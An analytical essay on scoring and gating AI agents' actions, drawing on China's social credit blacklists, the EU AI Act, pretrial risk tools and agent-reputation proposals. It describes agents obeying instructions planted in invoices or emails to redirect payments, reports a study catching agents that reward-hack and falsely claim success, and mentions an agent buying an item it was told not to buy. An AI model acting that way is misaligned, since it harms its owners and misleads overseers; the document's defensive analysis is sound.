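Companies could treat AI agents the same way without computing a trust score. The online shop might revoke an agent's permission to make payments after one wrong refund and add the agent to a shared list. If a bank, a courier firm and a travel site block every agent on the list, the agent can't book a hotel through the travel site because of that refund. Replacing a score with such a list could even make things worse, because a yes-or-no listing doesn't show how serious the fault was.

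Sharing a list also concentrates mistakes on fewer agents. Suppose ten companies each wrongly block 1% of agents. If their mistakes are independent, about 9.6% of agents will face a wrongful block from at least one company, but practically none will face one from all ten. If all ten copy one list with the same error rate, only 1% of agents will face a wrongful block, but those agents won't be able to work with any of the companies.

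### How many people the blacklist affects

At the end of August 2016, the court's list included nearly 5 million people, China Daily reported. By July 2019, courts had listed more than 14.5 million, equal to about 1% of China's population, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). They had also blocked the purchase of about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets. The ticket figures are not counts of people, and they don't show how many debtors paid as a result.

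MERICS found a lower share in 28 model cities, where all the blacklists together contained just over 700,000 people and companies, or 0.5% of the combined population. Between 70% and 90% of these listings were for ignoring court judgments. According to Cao, the Supreme People's Court said in January 2026 that the number of people added to its list was still falling. That could mean more people are obeying judgments, or that courts are listing fewer of those who don't.

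The evidence that the points changed people's behaviour is mostly anecdotal. The hospital employee in Rongcheng said she drove more carefully because of her score, while a taxi driver there said the scheme had nothing to do with people's lives.

The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people in China online in 2018, and 80% approved of social credit systems. But in a survey by the newspaper China Youth Daily, cited by MERICS, 83.9% were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. These results are compatible, since people can want the courts to punish cheats and still worry about mistakes.

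### The case for linked penalties and the case against

Officials defend the blacklist as a way to make people obey the courts. Meng Xiang, a director at the Supreme People's Court, told China Daily that the court wanted defaulters to "feel inconvenienced in every aspect of their lives". The government also wants to build trust in business because fraud and counterfeiting are widespread. MERICS notes that swindlers and companies that broke food safety rules could once move elsewhere and start again, which is a strong reason for authorities to share records.

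Some of the links make sense. Money a debtor spends on flights could go to the creditor, and barring him from running a company may protect the next lender. Others are much harder to defend. Some public schools refused to admit children because their parents were on the debtors' list, which went beyond the list's official purpose.

The penalties can also be out of proportion. MERICS found that the same blacklist included companies that had failed to pay small fines, in one case 600 yuan (about $90), and companies that had defaulted on loans of billions. A score based on the size of the debt would at least have distinguished between them.

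Local officials have also used blacklists for purposes that had little to do with credit. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that required lessons in Mandarin.

Getting off the lists can be difficult. Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017) describes the case of a lawyer, Mr Li, whom a court blacklisted in 2016. He waited three weeks before an official would talk to him. The court took him off the travel blacklist after he wrote a second apology, but he was still on another list that nobody had told him about, and it barred him from applying for credit cards. Horsley describes a man whose credit card application failed because his bank didn't know he was no longer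 on the blacklist.

Part of the problem is that records don't reliably reach the central databases. MERICS reports that for several types of blacklist, only 10–25% did. If corrections are shared as unreliably, a person can clear their name with one agency and still face penalties from another.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, China's Communist Party and State Council issued guidelines that restrict personal scores. Backer (2025), in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, reproduces them with an English translation. Local authorities may evaluate individuals, but only to help decide on rewards, and they may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away people's rights or gives them extra obligations must be based on national law or on national or local regulations. Once people complete the official credit repair process, authorities must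 promptly take them off the lists and lift the penalties.

The guidelines keep joint punishment, however. Under them, agencies should share their data by default, and serious offenders can still lose access to government funds, tax breaks, public contracts and civil service jobs. The guidelines also call for new blacklists in four fields, including property and the internet, and for online platforms to act together against dishonest businesses. China is therefore limiting what a personal score can do while extending the links between agencies. The guidelines also call for a social credit law, which officials have been drafting since at least 2020.

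Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a State Council plan to set common rules for evaluating companies' public credit and to combine the results with market assessments, partly to help small firms borrow. Company scores can be misleading too. Brussee notes that Alibaba had the highest possible credit score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour and official scrutiny.

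### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Union bans some kinds of social scoring under Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as governments. Using such a score is illegal if it leads to either of two results:

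- People receive worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- People receive worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour.

If a European city used AI to score its residents by Rongcheng's 2019 rules, it would probably be illegal to turn someone down for a hospital job because of traffic offences, under the first test, or to cut off a man's subsidies because he complained too often online, under the second. The ban wouldn't cover the village's pen-and-paper totals, because they don't involve an AI system. A simple blacklist could fall outside it for the same reason, even if it led to a dozen penalties, though other laws might apply.

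The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes them as non-binding. Credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection remain lawful if they have a clearly defined purpose and comply with EU and national law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A bank may assess a borrower using relevant financial data, but not data from unrelated parts of the borrower's social life. An insurer that used credit records to price car insurance would presumably have to show that the records were relevant.

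### When an agent's score affects its owner

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring protects only people, so blocking an AI agent doesn't violate it. An agent's score could still harm the person it acts for. It is unclear whether the ban would then apply, and for now any answer has to be inferred from the Act's wording.

If a gate stops the online shop's agent from making payments because the agent obeyed a planted instruction, the owner may lose business, but the score describes the software. A personal assistant is a harder case. If a woman uses her agent to dispute charges, cancel bookings and complain to her phone company, its log is largely a record of her own behaviour. If an AI system turned that log into a low trust score, and a landlord refused to rent her a flat because of it, she could argue that it was really a score of her, used in an unrelated context, and calling it an agent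 score might be a weak defence.

A bad score could also follow an owner from one agent to the next. According to MERICS, when China blacklists a company for "severe untrustworthiness", its legal representatives and the people directly responsible can also face penalties. An issuer of trust scores could likewise mark down every agent registered to the same person. This would be reasonable if the owner kept registering new agents to steal card numbers, but unfair if the owner had bought a popular agent, found that it obeyed planted instructions and replaced it. To tell these owners apart, the issuer would need to know whether each fault came from the owner's instructions, the software or an outside attack.

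## Whether one score should cover different kinds of action

A single trust score could allow an agent to make payments because the agent has a good record of reading files, much as a blacklist that keeps debtors off planes applies a finding about loans to travel. This is reasonable only if reliability in one kind of action carries over to the other. Philosophers and management researchers have long studied whether it does in people, and researchers have begun to measure this in agents.

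### Trusting someone to do something

The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. You might also trust your neighbour in general. That trust involves only A and B, and a single trust score is an attempt to measure it.

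Most philosophers who write about trust treat trusting someone to do a particular thing as basic, and derive trusting someone in general from it. Katherine Hawley, for example, defines trusting someone in general as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they have. By that definition, an agent's general score would have to hold for every job it takes on, so the score would be closer to the agent's worst result than to its average.

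Some philosophers disagree that all human trust starts with tasks. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother without thinking of any task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse task by task. These are good reasons for doubt, but they do little to support a general score for agents, because a gate is always applied to a particular action and the shop that runs it needs a prediction about that action.

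The harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe the action. A shop might trust an agent to "make payments", "refund a customer" or "refund a customer $240 for a lost parcel". A broad description mixes actions that fail at different rates, while a narrow one leaves the shop with hardly any past cases to learn from.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In a theory of trust at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that the three can vary independently. A capable manager might be generous to one employee and dishonest with everyone else, giving that employee reason both to trust the manager and to worry. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) combined 132 samples and found that each quality was linked to how much people trusted someone, independently of the other two.

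Ability is the least likely to carry over between tasks. Mayer and colleagues describe a person with excellent technical skills whom a company would trust with analysis but not with a first call to an important customer. An agent's ability probably carries over more when two tasks share more steps. For example, looking up an order and refunding it both require finding the right customer, but only the refund requires working out the right amount.

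Integrity means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. It is a better candidate for a single score because a rule such as "use only the access you have been given" applies equally to reading, deleting and paying. The evidence for a general factor in conduct partly supports this, though it is much stronger for conversations than for tool use. Temptation also varies between tasks, so an agent may have stayed within its permissions while reading files only because it never needed a file it couldn't open.

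Benevolence is the extent to which someone wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit. A shop can apply the idea without deciding whether its agent wants anything, by measuring whether the agent puts the shop first when interests conflict. Benevolence is directed at a particular party, so it might carry over between tasks for the same owner but not from one owner to another. A travel site's agent may serve the site faithfully in every task and still steer customers towards expensive hotels. A score that one organisation sends to another, as in AGTP-TRUST, is therefore a poor guide to whose interests the agent will put first.

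The division is useful because the cause of a failure shows where else to expect it. If an agent pays the wrong account because it misread a digit, the shop should worry about other tasks that involve copying numbers. If it pays the wrong account because it followed a hidden instruction, the shop should worry about every task in which the agent reads text from outsiders. A mark for one dimension can therefore apply to many types of action, even when the average of all four dimensions can't. For example, Agent A's mark of 35 for resisting planted instructions is a reason to worry about it answering email and booking hotels as well as paying invoices.

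### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

An operator does not have to choose between one score for everything and a separate score for each task. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise in which an agent's record on one skill counts partly towards its score on another. For two skills, their estimate is

T = (n₁x₁ + βn₂x₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ is the number of times the agent has attempted the skill being scored, and x₁ is its success rate. For the related skill, these are n₂ and x₂. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much an attempt at the related skill counts. If β is 0, each skill has its own score, and if β is 1 for every pair of skills, the agent has one global score. Statisticians call the methods in between partial pooling.

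Suppose an agent has looked up 40 orders, 38 of them correctly, and half of its payments have gone well. The table shows how its estimated success rate for payments varies with the number of payments it has made.

| Value of β | After 4 payments | After 100 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (partial pooling) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1 (one global score) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

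Even with β at 0.1, the 40 lookups have as much influence as the four payments. After 100 payments they hardly matter.

Whether borrowing helps depends on two kinds of error. A success rate based on four payments could be far off by chance. The lookup rate is more precise, but it measures something else. Suppose the shop knows the lookup rate exactly and it differs from the true payment rate by d. If v is the variance of a single payment's outcome, the average of n payments has a variance of v/n. An estimate that gives a weight of w to the lookup rate and 1 − w to the payment record then has an expected squared error of

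(1 − w)² × v/n + w² × d²

This is smallest when

w = (v/n) / (v/n + d²)

For a payment success rate near 50%, v is about 0.25. If the true lookup and payment rates differ by 10 points, the best weight on the lookup rate is 86% after four payments and 20% after 100. If they differ by 45 points, the best weight is 24% after four payments and about 1% after 100. The shop can't know the difference for a new agent, but it can estimate the typical difference from agents that have done both jobs.

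Xia and Wang tested the method on 12 simulated agents with four skills, arranged in two related pairs. They used each method's estimates to choose an agent for each skill. Because the agents were simulated, the researchers knew every agent's true ability and could calculate regret, meaning how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one, averaged over the skills. They ran 500 trials for each setting.

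Partial pooling worked best when agents differed a lot, had few recorded attempts, and the related skills were closely correlated. With large differences and one attempt per skill, its regret was 0.107, compared with 0.176 for separate scores. The two methods converged as records grew. When agents were similar, one global score was good enough. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing a fixed amount from other skills' records gave slightly higher regret than separate scores, by 0.018. A version that first estimated the correlation between skills, and borrowed only where it was positive, avoided that increase.

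The 39% improvement is impressive, but a shop should require far more than one attempt at each skill before it lets an agent make payments. The finding that the best method changes with the amount of evidence is more useful. An operator could reasonably borrow a lot of evidence at first and less as direct results come in, which the formula does automatically. Borrowed evidence can also be abused, so Xia and Wang recommend borrowing only for agents that have attempted the skill at least once.

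### Fourteen agents and seven apps

To study real agents, Xia and Wang used public results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps. The 14 agents combined four language models from 2023 and 2024 with four designs for planning and calling tools. All had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill it required, and compared the best agent overall with the best agent for each app.

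The best agent overall had an average score of 0.743. Choosing an agent for each app raised the average to 0.784 and the share of tasks completed from 48.8% (82 tasks) to 54.2% (91 tasks). Different agents came first for the phone app, the payment app Venmo and the music app Spotify.

The gain varied when the researchers looked at each difficulty level separately and at a second, harder set of 380 tasks.

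| Tasks | Average number per app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard set, level 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard set, level 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, level 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to correlation. When agents that do well on one app also do well on the others, choosing by app gains little. That is plausible, but chance could produce the same pattern. The researchers picked the best agent for each app and then measured it on the same tasks, so choosing by app could not do worse than choosing one agent. Lucky results also inflate the gain most when there are few tasks per app. The gains were largest in the three smallest groups and smallest in the largest group. Choosing agents on half of the tasks and scoring them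 on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

The comparison also doesn't test partial pooling, since it includes only the two extremes. It still gives useful evidence of how much a single choice loses. On the harder set, the loss was at most about one point in 100, which many operators would accept for a simpler system.

App names may also be a poor way to divide up tasks. Picking the best agent for each task in the standard set would have given an average score of 0.933. Choosing by app captured only about a fifth of that possible gain. Some of the rest is luck, but some probably reflects real differences between tasks within the same app, such as reading a list of payments and sending a payment.

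### Choosing an agent and permitting an action

AppWorld measures competence, but a decision to allow an action must also account for harm. The share of tasks completed does not distinguish an agent that gave up on a payment from one that sent the money to a stranger. A shop that chose agents by this figure could easily pick one that fails rarely but disastrously. The evidence is therefore much more useful for choosing which agent should do a job than for deciding whether any agent should be allowed to do it.

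Choosing an agent takes only a score that ranks agents well, while a gate needs a calibrated one. Borrowing can get the order right and the failure rates badly wrong. Suppose three agents have these true success rates, and each has a record of four payments and 40 lookups that matches them on average:

| Agent | Lookups | Payments | Average payment estimate with β at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 79% |
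| Second | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| Third | 94% | 40% | 67% |

Borrowing can lead to wrong decisions even when, as here, the two skills are perfectly correlated. The estimates rank the three agents correctly, but a gate with a 65% cutoff would let all of them make payments, even though none succeeds more than 60% of the time.

A better method would estimate an agent's success rate on payments from how its success rate on lookups compares with other agents'. In this group, each extra percentage point on lookups goes with five extra points on payments, so a new agent with 97% on lookups should succeed on about 55% of its payments. The shop needs payment results from other agents to make this estimate, just as car insurers needed claims data before they could use credit records.

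### Proposals for separate reputations

Several designs reject a single reputation score. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework for online marketplaces where software agents compete for work. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, which records the agent's success rate, how recent the evidence is and how rigorously the work was checked.

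Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client who needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. Another agent has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, and human experts reviewed the audits. A single success rate across all tasks would favour the first agent, which would score at least 90% against about 87% for the second. Chishti and colleagues ignore the debugging records, compare the records of security audits and choose the second agent.

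That is probably the right choice, mainly because experts checked the second agent's audits. Ignoring the debugging records entirely is harder to justify. With only 30 audits, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. Debugging results might help narrow that range, since finding a bug and finding a security flaw both involve reading code carefully. Complete separation is the same as setting β to 0, and the simulations suggest that this wastes information when there are few records and the skills are related. Chishti and colleagues offer a conceptual design that they have not tested.

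*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces the single score with a long list of numbers that represents an agent's reputation across topics. Reputation passes between agents through the work they give each other. If an agent with a strong medical reputation hires another for a medical job, some of that reputation passes to the second agent, but much less would pass for a finance job. An agent's reputation also depends partly on its own published content and on signals from outside the network. The software repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

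When a user searches for an agent, *TrustFlow* compares the topic of the search with each agent's list. Seliuchenko, who works for the agent company Robutler, tested this by running ten searches over 50 agents in eight fields. In the main test, 78% of the agents in the top five results belonged to the right field. With more data on the agents' work and a different formula for passing on reputation, the share rose to 88%, or 98% if an agent's secondary field also counted.

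These results show that the method can find medical agents for medical questions, but not that those agents are any good, because a result counted as correct if the agent's assigned field matched the search. Topics are also a poor substitute for action types. Reading a patient's file, changing it and deleting it are all medical tasks, but a hospital would want very different evidence before allowing each one.

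A third proposal keeps a role for a general score. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) separate reputation, which is an agent's public record, from trust, which depends on the task and on who delegates it. They prefer a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work, such as translating legal documents, partly because an agent can build an excellent overall record from simple, low-risk jobs.

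But they would let an agent with a reputation score above some threshold have standing permission to do routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, the agent would get access only for the task at hand, sometimes after a person had approved it. This division is sensible because when a mistake does little harm and staff can undo it, a more precise score may not be worth the effort of collecting the evidence. For high-stakes work, raising the cutoff as the potential harm increases would not be enough, because the score itself could be wrong for that kind of action.

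Tomašev and colleagues also suggest revoking an agent's current permissions if its reputation suddenly drops. A general score is better suited to this use, as an alarm, than to granting access. A sudden drop could mean that an update has gone wrong or that someone has taken control of the agent, and either could affect everything it does. An operator can reasonably apply evidence of bad conduct to more kinds of action than evidence of good conduct, as long as a false alarm does less harm than leaving a faulty agent running.

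The evidence offers only limited support for using one score, which can work when an agent's tasks are closely related, mistakes do little harm and the agents being compared have similar strengths. Payments, deletions and access to private data rarely meet those conditions.

### Three predictions about one defendant

American courts use separate predictions when they decide whether to release people before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation introduced in 2013, gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

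The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and gives them different points for each outcome. The table shows some of them. The software then converts the first two totals to the scale from 1 to 6, and raises the flag if the third total is at least 4.

| Fact | Missing court (out of 7) | New arrest (out of 13) | Violent arrest (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed two or more court dates in the past two years | 4 | 2 | 0 |
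| Had another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Has served a sentence in jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is for a violent offence | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Two imaginary defendants show why this matters. The first is 40 and charged with shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction for a minor, non-violent offence and missed two court dates last year. The PSA scores him 5 for the risk of missing court and 3 for the risk of a new arrest, and does not flag him for violence. The second is 20 and charged with assault. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a minor assault. The PSA scores him 3 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, and flags him for violence.

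Both defendants average 4, but the court should worry about different things with each. A text reminder might be all the first defendant needs, but it would do nothing about the risk of another assault by the second. In a 2020 study of people summoned to court for minor offences in New York City, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that text reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth.

The PSA's separate scores prevent one risk from hiding another, but each score is only moderately accurate. In a 2020 study of the PSA in Kentucky, DeMichele and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.65 for each of the three outcomes, where guessing would give 0.5. They also found signs that the score for missing court worked somewhat differently for Black and white defendants.

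The violence flag has drawn especially sharp criticism. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle pointed out in a 2019 article, *The Problems With Risk Assessment Tools*, that about nine in ten people whom the PSA flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial. They also objected that such tools rely on arrest and conviction records, which partly reflect where and whom the police choose to search. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted risk assessment, withdrew its support for these tools.

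Combining the three outputs wouldn't solve either problem, and it would make the weakness of the violence prediction harder to see because the more common outcomes would dominate the total. For the same reason, a rare and serious failure by an AI agent needs its own prediction. Even if that prediction is too weak to use, the operator will know to rely on some other protection.

Separate predictions can also be combined again when a decision is made. Many courts use a grid that turns the scores for missing court and a new arrest into one recommended level of supervision. Depending on the grid, the shoplifter and the 20-year-old could get the same level. Judges also may not follow the recommendation. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the PSA's results only in randomly selected cases. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that seeing them had little overall effect on the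 judge's decisions. Similarly, separate scores for an agent are useful only if the gate treats different risks differently.

### When two kinds of action can share a score

An operator can reasonably use the same score for two types of action if both fail for the same reasons and about equally often, and the operator has direct evidence about each.

Whether one score should cover two kinds of action depends more on why they fail than on what they are called. The online shop's refunds go back to the card the customer used, so most mistakes come from choosing the wrong order or amount. Store credits go wrong in the same ways. A supplier's payment goes to the account written on an invoice, so a planted instruction can redirect it. Refunds and supplier payments are both payments, but refunds have more in common with store credits. Under the EU's ban on social scoring, a court may have to decide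 whether two social contexts are related. Asking whether two kinds of action fail for the same reasons is a more precise version of that test, and a shop can check this by reading through its agent's past mistakes.

A shared cause of failure doesn't justify a shared score if the failure rates differ. Suppose 20 of the agent's 2,000 refunds went wrong, along with 12 of its 200 store credits. The failure rates are 1% and 6%, and chance would almost never produce such a large gap. A shared score would put both at about 1.5%, a quarter of the rate for store credits. Small differences are acceptable if the combined rate would lead to the same decision about each kind of action as its own rate would.

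A shop needs direct evidence because it can't check the failure rate of an action its agent has never tried. By the rule of three, 60 supervised store credits without a mistake would put the failure rate below about 5%, and 300 would put it below about 1%. If the shop has strong evidence that the two actions fail at similar rates in other copies of the same agent, it can supervise fewer. It should also collect new results after every update.

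Some actions are too dangerous to test in live use. An agent may have read a million files correctly but never deleted one, and the shop shouldn't let it practise deleting on the only copy of its accounts. Instead, the shop can count how many files the agent deletes by mistake when asked to clear out old ones on a duplicate of the system.

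## What can be used in place of a single score

Suppose agents A and B, which both average 80, each make two requests to the online shop's gate. One is to read a shared folder of price lists that only staff can edit. The other is to pay a supplier's $240 invoice that came by email. A gate that compares the average with a cutoff of 75 allows all four requests, although agent A is much better suited to reading the folder than to paying the invoice. The shop could use several other kinds of gate, which need different information and fail in different ways.

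### Passing every check separately

The shop can keep the marks separate. The gate then receives the whole profile and allows an action only if the agent reaches a minimum on every dimension. A veto inside a score works in a similar way, but a profile has no total for strong marks to raise.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* applies this rule to test results. It takes a pass that a benchmark has already recorded and puts it through four checks:

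- **Competence:** Does the benchmark's own grading code still pass the saved work?
- **Reward hacking:** Did the agent work out its answer, or type in a value with no calculation behind it?
- **Deception:** Does the agent's claim of success match the regraded result?
- **Reliability:** Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs?

Five agents recorded 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, but only 19 of those passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four.

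The separate results also show what to fix. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the reward-hacking check on 12 of its 18 passes, while Claude Opus 5 failed it on 3 of 20 and had more trouble with regrading. On Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes changed band, the main problem was reliability.

Failing a check doesn't prove that the work was bad, because a pass also fails if nobody can rerun the grading code offline. Leaving those cases out raises the first figure only to 25.7%, though. The reliability check is also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one round of repeated runs, and on 46.0% of 50 of those tasks in another. When the researchers planted correct answers in clean runs, the reward-hacking check caught 36 of the 38 that no code had produced, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's code had written out.

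The main drawback of this rule is that it rejects good agents. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good agents, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, pass all ten, and the rule rejects the other 40%. For the rule to reject only 5% of good agents, each check could wrongly fail only about one in 200. Fewer good agents are rejected if the checks tend to wrongly fail the same ones.

Examiners of surgeons also have to decide whether to rely on a single score. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons performed eight simulated operations. Nine passed on their total marks, including all the senior trainees, but only one passed every operation. A compromise that required a good total and a pass on at least half the operations also passed nine trainees.

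Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students who had to pass three exams. Each exam's marks were fairly reliable, but agreement between the combined pass-or-fail decision and the students' estimated true standing was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was also low for each exam alone because so few students failed, so combining the exams was only part of the cause. The university allowed two resits of each exam, and Möltner and colleagues estimated that only about half of the students below the required standard would then fail overall. A developer who can retest an agent until it passes has the same advantage as a student who can resit an exam.

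### Letting each user set the priorities

A shop that pays invoices all day should care more about agent A's weakness than a shop that only reads its own files. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) proposes a way for users to express such priorities without choosing exact weights. The software draws many random sets of weights and finds the model with the highest weighted sum for each set. A model's score is the share of draws it wins.

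The user gives each dimension a setting. If every setting is 1, the software draws evenly from all possible sets of weights. Raising one setting makes large weights on that dimension more common, and raising them all keeps the weights closer to their averages.

Agent A beats agent B whenever resisting planted instructions gets less than a quarter of the weight. With every setting at 1, that happens in 58% of draws, even though the two agents' plain averages tie. For invoices, the shop might set resisting planted instructions to 3 and everything else to 1, and agent B would win 90% of draws. If the shop reversed those settings for the shared folder, agent A would win 92% of draws.

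Steinle tried the method on published results for 21 language models on one benchmark and 8 on another. GPT-4 had the best plain average on the first benchmark, and Llama 2 had the best on the second. GPT-4 won on both when he prioritised robustness, as did Llama 2 when he prioritised privacy. He also tried discarding only models that another model dominated across the dimensions, but this was little help in choosing one because it left at least 11 of the 21 and 7 of the 8.

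Because only first places count, Ernie won almost no draws despite having the second-highest average of the 21 models. Open-Assistant, which ranked 17th, won 9.8% of draws because it did best on fairness. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent runners-up. A bigger problem for a gate is that every draw has a winner, even if all the models are dangerous. The method can help a shop choose an agent, but the shop still needs another rule to decide whether the winner is good enough.

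### Limiting the action itself

Both of these designs need test results, which a company may not have for an unfamiliar agent. The company may not even know that software is making the request, because some agents work through a customer's own browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses (unrelated to Quadri's KYA software), therefore recommends limits on the action as well as checks on the agent.

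For each consequential request, the service first checks the digital signature of whoever runs the agent. It then checks that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it applies its own rules, such as capping spending or asking the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible before it happens. If the request passes, the service sends the customer a receipt, and the customer can challenge the result. The first two checks work only if the agent identifies itself, but the service's own rules apply to everyone.

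The shop could allow payments only to accounts it has paid before. If a hidden line then fooled agent A or agent B into trying to pay a new account, the payment would be blocked. The shop wouldn't need to know how often either agent obeys such lines. But the rule wouldn't stop an agent from paying the right supplier twice.

Being able to reverse an action reduces the loss in the cutoff formula. With a benefit of $20 and a loss of $240, the cutoff is 0.92, as it was for the refund. If the shop can recover nine out of ten mistaken payments, the average loss falls to $24 and the cutoff to 0.55. A fairly rough estimate of the agent's reliability may then be enough.

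Limits also delay large but legitimate payments. A $50 cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, and an agent can still lose $5,000 in 100 payments, so the shop needs a daily cap too. Some actions, such as reading a private file, can't be reversed.

Receipts may not settle a dispute. Fortune (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A useful receipt would have to include what the user asked for.

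Confirmations become less effective the more often people see them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The software vendor Hyrax, in a second-hand account of a test by Anthropic, reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may read more carefully when the question is bigger and comes less often, although a plan also contains more to object to. The shop would do better to ask about a few large payments than about every small one.

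### Letting the score advise and a person decide

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, uses measurements to recommend how much authority an agent should have, and leaves any increase to a person. Like Hood's AGTP-TRUST, the proposal is an Internet-Draft. The software measures five properties from signed logs that the agent can't edit:

| Property | What the software measures |
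|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent is confident about actions that the rules permit and doubtful about those they forbid |
| Judgement | Whether it asks a person for help at the right moments |
| Effectiveness | How often it reaches its goal |
| Precision | How rarely it has to undo its own actions |
| Adaptability | Whether it changes its approach after a refusal |

Each property has a score from 0 to 1. Sato keeps the scores separate because an overconfident agent that finishes its work needs different treatment from a well-calibrated agent that keeps undoing its work. There is also a weighted average, but it is only for display, and operators must not automatically change an agent's authority based on it alone.

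The software recommends giving an agent more authority when all five scores are high enough, each is based on at least 20 sessions, none is falling and the agent has had no serious incident for 30 days. A person then approves or refuses. Rules can also use the separate scores to decide automatically what an agent may do within the authority it already has. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may adjust sensitive network routes only if it scores at least 0.80 for judgement and meets lower minimums on three other properties.

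This design needs little of people's attention, since they decide about an agent every few weeks instead of about every action. But it can be slow when something goes wrong, because Sato lets operators automate only the least urgent reductions in authority, while the more urgent ones wait for a person. AWS's immediate demotion seems much safer.

The five properties also miss agent A's weakness. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction to make a payment and the rules permit the payment, its scores for self-assessment and effectiveness can rise. Its precision score falls only if someone notices and the agent has to undo the payment. An agent's judgement score could also fall even though it was right to ask for help. If a person approves the request in under 30 seconds, the default rule treats it as trivial and counts it slightly against the agent, so a tired reviewer who approves everything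 immediately could lower the score.

### Keeping one number and attaching what it hides

A designer can also keep the trust score and add the information people need to interpret it. Nag and colleagues include the composite, all ten marks and a confidence value for each in AgentAudit's final report. Quadri gives the reasons for each risk score, much as lenders explain why they refuse a loan. For example, the bank's document-checking agent scores 42, including 20 points for its third-party origin and 15 for the personal data it handles.

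If each of agent A's and agent B's marks comes from 100 separate tests, the scores could look like this, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Agent | Score | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (77–83) | Resisting planted instructions: 35 (26–45) |
| B | 80 (76–84) | All four marks tie at 80 (71–87) |

This takes almost no extra work, because the issuer already has the marks. But it makes no difference if the gate still compares only the 80 with its cutoff. The shop could add a rule that sends a payment to staff when the lowest mark is below 60. The gate would then partly require agents to pass every dimension and would wrongly stop some good agents for the same reason.

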